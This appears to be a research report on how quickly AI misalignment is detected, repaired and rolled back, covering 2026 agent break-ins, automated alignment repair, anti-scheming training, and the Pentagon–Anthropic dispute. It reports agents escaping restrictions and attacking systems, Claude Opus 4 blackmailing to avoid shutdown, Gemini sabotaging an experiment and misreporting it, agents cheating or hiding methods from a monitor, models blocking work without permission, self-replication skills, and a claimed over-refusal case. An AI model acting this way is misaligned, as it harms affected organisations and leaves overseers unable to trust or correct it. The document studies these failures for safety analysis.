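| Google's Gemini test | | 13–22 |
| Medicare portal | 6–11 | 12 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | 1 |
| Training run of 20 September | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Disclosure took well over seven weeks in five of the seven cases. Only four cases have a discovery date, and of those, only Anthropic's certainly went undiscovered for more than seven weeks. The Medicare case did too if OpenAI learned of it after 6 August.

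The seven-week figure is only a rough standard, because the model that takes the lead often comes from another company and may not share the fault. The figure also doesn't measure how different the new model is. The time between a developer's own releases is probably a better comparison, but Anthropic's 12 to 16 weeks were also longer than the average of about ten weeks between its Opus releases. By the time Anthropic found out what Opus 4.7 had done, Mythos 5 and the research model had also committed breaches.

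Some harm happens too quickly for either comparison to matter. At Hugging Face, the agents went from a first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. That speed makes OpenAI's response to an incident on 20 September look less reassuring. An agent had escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until people intervened. OpenAI had said in its August report that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond quickly to an alert, but nothing automatically stopped this training run.

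### Early enough or too late?

These incidents can be read as correction working roughly as the optimists expected, with warnings coming while the damage was still small. The only customer content that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such exercises. The worst of Anthropic's breaches exposed several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The warnings prompted Anthropic's review, were followed by pauses at both companies, and led OpenAI to strengthen its monitoring before the September incident.

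The agents obtained credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private code. The damage was small partly because of what the agents happened to be pursuing. Agents with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done much more damage. In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

Others may conclude that the warnings came too late, because newer models were already in training or in use. The first note on OpenAI's message board appeared on 12 May and the attack began 60 days later, so a twelve-week correction cycle begun on 12 May would not have finished in time. The research model behind most of the attack had been trained while the message board existed. OpenAI does not say that the model learned its habits there, but if it did, the delay allowed one generation's fault to pass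 to the next. Outsiders had even less time, because OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a day before the wiki incident became public and eight days before the RubyGems incident did.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, the independent researcher who found the May probing of Hugging Face, believes that catching it at the time could have prevented the July attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. That is uncertain, because OpenAI saw related activity in May but did not recognise its importance.

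The record supports the optimists only in part. Misalignment did appear early and in weak forms, and the agents made little effort to hide it from people. But the people who saw it often failed to recognise it, and those who recognised it did not always tell others who could have used the warning. Both failures are easier to fix than a complete absence of warning signs would be, but they used up most of the time that the warnings had provided.

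### Incidents that nobody has found

These delays exclude incidents that nobody has found yet, however long they have lasted, so the known cases may make detection look faster than it is. Known cases are also more likely to involve public websites, because outsiders can find traces there but have little chance of finding misbehaviour that stays inside a developer's own network. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reported that researchers had found further undisclosed attacks, including some on Australian government sites, and signs that the agents might still have been active in September.

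Counts of known incidents vary widely by source. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told the state's investigators about more than 80. If so, the public knew of at most a third of them. The allegation is unproven, and losing control of an agent does not mean that it attacked anyone. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be trivial.

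The missing cases could also bias the record in the other direction. A developer that catches a misbehaving agent within minutes, before it reaches anyone else's systems, may never disclose the incident. Many of OpenAI's undisclosed incidents might have been caught this early, in which case its typical delay in noticing misbehaviour is shorter than the published cases suggest.

Detection delays also tend to look shorter for recent incidents than for older ones, because recent incidents that take a long time to detect have not yet come to light. Suppose detection takes between 1 and 16 weeks, with each whole number of weeks equally likely, so the true average is 8.5 weeks. Among incidents that happened ten weeks ago, only those detected within ten weeks are known, and their average delay is 5.5 weeks. Among incidents from four weeks ago, the average is 2.5 weeks. Delays would seem to be falling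 sharply even though detection had not become faster. The drop from three months in Anthropic's case to minutes in OpenAI's September incident may reflect better monitoring, but by the end of November no incident from 20 September could have had a recorded delay of much more than ten weeks.

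## Whether faults can be fixed and deployments reversed

A developer that finds a fault can retrain the model, withdraw it, or do both. In 2026 retraining became much faster for faults that researchers know how to measure. How quickly a developer can withdraw a model depends mainly on who has copies of it and who relies on it.

### Automated repair

In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, reward hacking, power seeking, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

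Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then posted the result for the other four to build on and started again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.

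Chen and colleagues measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed. On each benchmark, this is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the model's score before the repair. If a model resists users' false claims in 60% of cases and training raises this to 90%, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean. Gains of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%, so an agent could not do well by neglecting one benchmark. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

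The agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, the automated audit, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer with a single test for a fault may therefore end up with a model that does better on that test but little better elsewhere.

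### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose repairs for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The researchers then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

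The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents made about 150 attempts at each failure, and the researchers reported the best. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

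In Anthropic's results on deception, the agents' lead over humans depends on which figures are compared. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' main advantage may have been the number of things they could try. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests that a lack of ideas was not limiting them.

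### What it does to a correction cycle

Researchers used to devise and test repairs themselves, but for faults like these, agents can now do much of that work in a couple of days. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already described, in *A3*, an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with minimal human help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.

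Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In this experiment, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri could not also serve as an independent check.

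Automating one part of the cycle has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose devising and trying repairs takes four weeks of the twelve-week cycle used in earlier examples. If agents do this in 60 hours, the cycle falls to about 8.4 weeks. To keep up with the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, it would have to fall to a little over six weeks. The remaining reduction would have to come from finding faults sooner, diagnosing them faster, or spending less time on the final checks, which could make the repair less reliable.

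The agents also started with faults that people had already noticed, defined and built benchmarks for. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Serious failures may also appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Fifty two-day trials would take 100 days if run one at a time, or ten days if run ten at a time. The researchers therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

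People also need to know whether they can trust the agents' work. A review of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to hide forbidden methods from the monitor, but none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, which made the cheating easier to catch.

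*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises an objection that applies even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. Agents could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither they nor people notice, leaving the developer confident in a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers partly to avoid this. Their study is good evidence that AI can speed up the repair of known faults. But the argument for a sufficient margin relies most on research into how to align systems that people can no longer easily judge, and the study doesn't test that research.

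### Training against covert behaviour

Most of the ten failures are fairly easy to see in a model's answers. But when a model hides what it is doing, a developer may not be able to tell whether a repair has worked or the model has become better at hiding. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes Apollo's attempt with OpenAI to train away covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

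The two organisations trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibited covert action and strategic deception, and required the model to refuse and alert someone if it could not comply. The training used a narrow range of situations. Different researchers then built 26 evaluations covering other situations and other kinds of misbehaviour, including sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

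| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a covert action | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer, but the models also mentioned being tested more often. When the researchers edited o3's written reasoning, the model took more covert actions if they removed remarks about a test and fewer if they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the evaluations.

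The table gives a rough upper limit on how much of the improvement could come from the models recognising tests and saying so. If every run in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action, that would explain 4.5 points of its 12.6-point fall, or about a third. For o4-mini, it would explain about two-thirds. Stated awareness therefore cannot explain the whole improvement in either model. But the calculation leaves out awareness that the models didn't mention.

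The training reduced deception by less in conversations modelled on real ones. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a fall from 31.4% to 14.2% in these conversations, where a model might, for instance, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. OpenAI measured this reduction differently from the earlier one, so the two are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why this one was smaller. The models may have recognised the other evaluations more easily as tests, or the principles may have worked better against the dramatic deceptions in those evaluations than against everyday overstatement.

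The researchers also tested the same repair on a known fault by training o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The repair largely suppressed this goal, but further probing still found cases where the model acted on it. The researchers had not trained the model to resist retraining, and a model that did resist might be harder to repair.

### Behaving well for the grader

A July 2026 follow-up examined why a trained model behaves well. During reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores what the model produces. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

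In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model sides with its graders or its developer by giving it false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain coding style while the developer prefers the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses that style in 70% of its programs and the second in 25%, the model's "grader gap" is 45 points. A gap near zero means the model favours neither side, and a negative gap means it sides with the developer.

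The researchers applied this to several versions of o3 saved during a training run that aimed only at capability. The gap tended to grow during training. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what the grader appeared to reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Its choice depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or completing the task.

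To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its graders. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the measure seems to work as intended. But the o3 versions had not been through safety training, so the result does not show how strongly the released model depended on its grader.

A developer who tries to fix a fault by punishing misbehaviour might only teach such a model what the grader currently penalises. The model would then pass the developer's tests, where it predicts that it will be graded, but could still misbehave where it predicts that it won't be.

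### Whether repairs last

A repair also has to last through later training. When OpenAI and Apollo gave the repaired o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. This is still far below the original 8.7%, but the model had begun to treat its principles as slightly less binding. Anthropic found in a small model that the benefits of better alignment data persisted through later reinforcement learning, but this was an easier test because the later training was also meant to make the model harmless. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' repairs would last through long training on other tasks.

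A new generation of models usually starts from a newly trained base, so developers have to repeat the repair, though they can reuse the method and the data. The best-documented example is blackmail. In up to 96% of runs of a fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has used blackmail on that test.

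Anthropic found that the obvious fix, training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations very like the test, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Because those examples hardly resemble the test, their success is better evidence that the model learned something general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on situations similar to the test, almost never committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

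A perfect score on a famous test is limited evidence, though. In Haiku 4.5's system card, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic declined to give full results for an expanded set of these scenarios. The model's outputs had often mentioned that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for different failures in models from six companies, using new simulations, and found them. In one simulation, an AI research agent objected to an experiment its team had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, reported that the experiment had completed normally, and admitted the change only when its supervisor asked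 direct questions. None of the Claude models sabotaged the experiment covertly, but several blocked or altered it without permission and told the team afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5.

Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for scenarios likely to produce failures, so these rates don't predict real behaviour or rank the models fairly. Twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%. But the results suggest that fixing blackmail doesn't fix every case in which a model puts its own judgement above its instructions.

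### Repair without a known cause

In September 2026, Anthropic reassessed its models' break-ins at outside organisations, which it had first described as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It concluded that the models had been misaligned, both in dismissing evidence that they were on the real internet and in pursuing their task recklessly. It based this partly on rerunning the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. When Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

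Anthropic then rebuilt a similar situation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic had not found a definitive cause, but it suspected that newer training environments explained the improvement, since more alignment training reduced this kind of biased reasoning in a separate test. The newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would behave in a real one.

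A fall from 80% to 30% is a substantial improvement, but developers who do not know what caused a fault cannot be sure that they removed the cause, or predict whether the fault will return in the next model. Alignment results can also get worse from one model to the next, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

An incomplete repair can increase the danger. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley. A developer won't release a model so faulty that a disaster would probably ruin the company. If a partial repair makes releasing the model worth the risk for the developer, but not for everyone else, the developer may release it.

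Suppose a model would earn its developer 10 units and benefit other people by 20. In a disaster, the developer would lose 50 units and society as a whole would lose 1,000. The developer gains from releasing the model if the chance of disaster is below 20%, but society gains only if it is below 3%. A repair that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% would therefore lead the developer to release the model, raising society's expected loss from zero to 100 units, against a total benefit of 30. Competition can widen the gap between the developer's threshold and society's, because a developer that expects a rival to take the market has more to lose by waiting.

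### Withdrawing a model

Guest and colleagues advise developers to keep their ability to change or end a deployment, for example by running models on their own computers and letting customers use them over the internet. Developers can then replace the model for everyone at once.

OpenAI rolled back a model update in April 2025. It had released the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind most ChatGPT conversations, on 24 and 25 April, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was finished about five days after the release began.

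OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Its routine tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

This was close to the best case for reversal because millions of people could see the fault, the previous version was ready to use, and OpenAI controlled every copy. A developer would not learn as quickly of a fault that appears only rarely, or only inside a company's own network.

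Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 even faster, but for a different reason. It launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled both for all customers on 12 June. The US government had issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably cut off everyone because it could not quickly verify its users' nationality.

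According to the maxrave.dev blog post *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shutdown Is Trending on X Again*, Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a method of jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic argued that the technique was narrow and that other companies' models offered the same capabilities. Both the directive and the reported concern were about who could use the model and for what. Fable 5 was not suspended for being misaligned, and subscribers regained access before mid-July.

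The suspension shows that a developer can shut off a frontier model for all its customers within days, and that a government can force it to. It is weak evidence about whether a company would do this voluntarily over an ambiguous sign of misalignment, when it would lose revenue and rivals would still be selling their models.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone adopt the new version or delete the old one. People with the weights can also undo the developer's work. Guest and colleagues wrote in 2023 that retraining such a model to serve someone else's aims could cost as little as hundreds of dollars. Open weights do allow outsiders to find and repair faults, though these repairs protect only the people who install them. Anthropic published its agents' software so that others could use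 it to find and repair faults.

How much this affects the margin at the frontier depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, though it may have changed since. That is about the length of one twelve-week correction cycle, so if a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, its developer might have time for one full attempt at learning to control it before others can download models of similar ability. An open-weight model may not have the same faults as the closed model, but its developer may have less time and money to look for faults.

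A closed model could also escape recall if it copied itself to computers outside its developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, studied this in *RepliBench* (2025). It divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. It built 86 tasks in 20 groups to test these skills.

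Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups when it got ten attempts at each task, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights from poorly protected systems, but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that success on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but cautioned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

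Allowing ten attempts greatly raises the chance of success. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten corresponds to only about 6.7% per attempt. A model with that chance on each of the four parts would get them all right the first time about once in 50,000 tries. A real model might be able to retry some steps unnoticed, but a failed theft could also alert its developer.

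The obstacles to self-replication may not last. Anthropic has reported experiments suggesting that small models may within months be able to copy themselves between household devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not trying to replicate, but they used some of the skills that replication requires when they obtained credentials and took control of the company's machines.

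### Dependence on a deployed model

Even when a developer controls every copy, withdrawing a model becomes harder as people come to rely on it. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others missed its warmth or regarded it as a companion. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

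The withdrawal had nothing to do with a dangerous fault. If it had, OpenAI would probably have stood by its decision. But this withdrawal should have been easy to sustain, since users had a more capable replacement, and they still got it reversed. A company that relies on one model for customer service or software development has more at stake than those users. To switch models, it may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its own tests and get approval for a substitute, and the staff who used to do the work may have left.

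Customers' dependence on a model also means a developer needs a stronger warning before withdrawing it. Suppose leaving a faulty model in use would cause $1 billion of damage if the fault proved serious. If withdrawing the model costs $10 million, it makes sense to do so once the chance of a serious fault exceeds 1%. If customers' dependence has raised the cost to $200 million, the chance has to exceed 20%. A developer with dependent customers will therefore tend to wait longer for better evidence.

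Institutions can also take much longer to recover from a supplier's mistake than the supplier takes to reverse it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. AI developers can reduce the risk of similar disruption by keeping an earlier, well-tested version of each model available and having customers practise switching to it, though this only helps if the earlier version does not have the same fault.

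## How military competition affects the margin

Armed forces also come to depend on the AI models they use. Companies may lose customers by delaying a product, but a government may fear that delaying a weapon will lose it a war. In the race model, that fear corresponds to high enmity, which lowers the level of safety the leader chooses.

A company can postpone a launch, but a military under attack has to respond with whatever it has, so the enemy sets much of the pace of deployment. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states would speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. Because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, each side may also misjudge how strong the other is. Secrecy worsens this problem and keeps out the independent testers and researchers who found several of the faults of 2026.

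Automation can remove the time for human correction even when a person is formally in charge. Suppose a system proposes targets and an officer needs one minute to check each one. The officer can check every proposal at 30 an hour, but only a quarter of them at 240 an hour. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an average of 1.8 wrong ones go unchecked every hour at the higher rate. The force can add officers, but it may not be able to slow the system down while an attack is under way.

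### The January 2026 memorandum

The clearest official statement of this pressure is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and claimed that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." By "imperfect alignment" he may have meant AI systems that don't do what people intend, or offices and plans that don't fully agree. He did not define the term, but he later used "aligns" in the second sense. He gave no evidence for his comparison of the risks.

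The sentence also doesn't distinguish between uses of AI. One of the seven projects in the memorandum gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, many of whom presumably do office work. Another develops AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Imperfect alignment that might be tolerable in the first project could be disastrous in the second.

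Hegseth ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order sets no minimum time for testing, and 30 days is about a third of the twelve-week correction cycle in earlier examples. Under it, the department could have deployed Grok 4 before xAI had published its safety report.

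The deadline also creates a heavy workload. If four developers each release a model every eight weeks and each approval takes 30 days, the department has about two models in approval at any time. Suppliers could help by giving the department's testers early access to new models.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to remove, along with rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring and permission to operate software. He wanted officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not in a statute. He also asked for measures of how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not for a count of errors or near misses.

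Parts of the plan could make correction easier. Hegseth wanted operators to give feedback within days, and he wanted systems built so that the department can replace one component without rebuilding the rest. If operators report faults and someone acts on the reports, these measures make it faster to correct a model and easier to withdraw a bad one.

An older model isn't necessarily safer. Mythos 5.2 did far better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox test, so a customer that updated quickly would have had the better-behaved model sooner. But new models can also be worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra was. A fixed deadline helps only if the department is willing to miss it when a model fails its tests.

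### How far the plan has gone

Some of the orders took effect quickly. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said he had set up a team authorized to waive non-statutory requirements, and that the department now treated barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, issued partly under the January memorandum, tells every leader in the service to dismantle barriers.

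Experts quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* thought the reforms could give the military a better structure for adopting new technology. None of this shows how many models reached users within 30 days, or whether anyone shortened a test to meet that deadline. Outsiders could tell only if the department published the dates of release, approval and first use.

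Hegseth had already cut the office best placed to notice shortened tests. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to independently assess, for Congress and the defense secretary, whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

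The armed services carry out most operational tests themselves, so halving this office did not halve testing. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports on the results independently of the people who want the weapon. With half the staff, it can examine fewer programmes, or each one less closely. Hegseth ordered the cuts seven months before the AI memorandum and mainly on grounds of efficiency, so they are weak evidence about the effects of an AI race. But the smaller office now has to keep up with models that change every few weeks.

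The case for accepting more risk is that slow procurement has dangers too. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that falling behind has become a far greater risk than overspending or moving too quickly. It quotes Hegseth: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The article also warns that reform will fail if it undermines the tests of whether new equipment works. This warning is particularly important for misalignment, because a fault that testers miss during acquisition becomes an operational risk once soldiers use the system.

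### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". New contracts were to allow "any lawful use". The department was already arguing with Anthropic over this demand.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous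 warfare.

Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it could not yet do this reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic objected to its use for surveillance because it believed that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

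The department held that the law should govern its use of AI and that no company should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael claimed Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

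Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in California | Blocked the government's measures temporarily |
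| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second designation, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in her case applies only when an "adversary" might sabotage a system. She saw no sign that officials feared sabotage, since the day after the designation Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

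The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

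On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Under the September ruling, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department.

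### Permitted use or misalignment

Most of the dispute was about permitted use. A perfectly aligned model could still carry out mass surveillance if its users wanted it to, so better correction would not have settled that disagreement. The restriction on autonomous weapons is closer to a question of misalignment, because Anthropic based it on how reliably Claude behaves. In effect, Anthropic said its model was not ready for a consequential deployment, and the customer replied that Anthropic had no right to decide that.

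The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives could be lost as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's evidence included an earlier case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin gave little weight to a similar example from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped solve the problem.

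A refusal that a developer deliberately trained into a model is not misalignment by the developer's standards, although it may look like misalignment to a soldier who needs an answer. But the judges' concern went beyond deliberate refusals. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply to every frontier model, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Claude with a rival's model therefore does not reduce unpredictability.

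The California case also showed how hard it would be to correct a model in military use. Once the department has deployed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. To fix a fault, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers have to test and approve.

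Under this arrangement, the department can see the model misbehave, but only Anthropic can retrain it, and Anthropic will not know about the misbehaviour unless the department reports it. Reports may arrive late or omit secret details that would reveal the cause. Other developers presumably face the same difficulty on classified networks.

Withdrawal was slow too. Hegseth found an urgent need to act against Anthropic, but the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove the company's products, enough time for two twelve-week correction cycles. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude the same day. The deadline was meant to allow an orderly transition, and the department might move faster if a model were causing harm, but its length suggests how much of the department's work had come to depend on Claude within two years.

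Developers may also have learned from the dispute to keep quiet about their doubts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable for some military task now knows that it could lose the contract by saying so. The appeals court's reasoning could add to this pressure, because developers train models to refuse dangerous tasks and the court counted such training as manipulation. But the ruling allows, and does not require, the government to exclude a supplier for such training, and developers can still correct deception or reward hacking.

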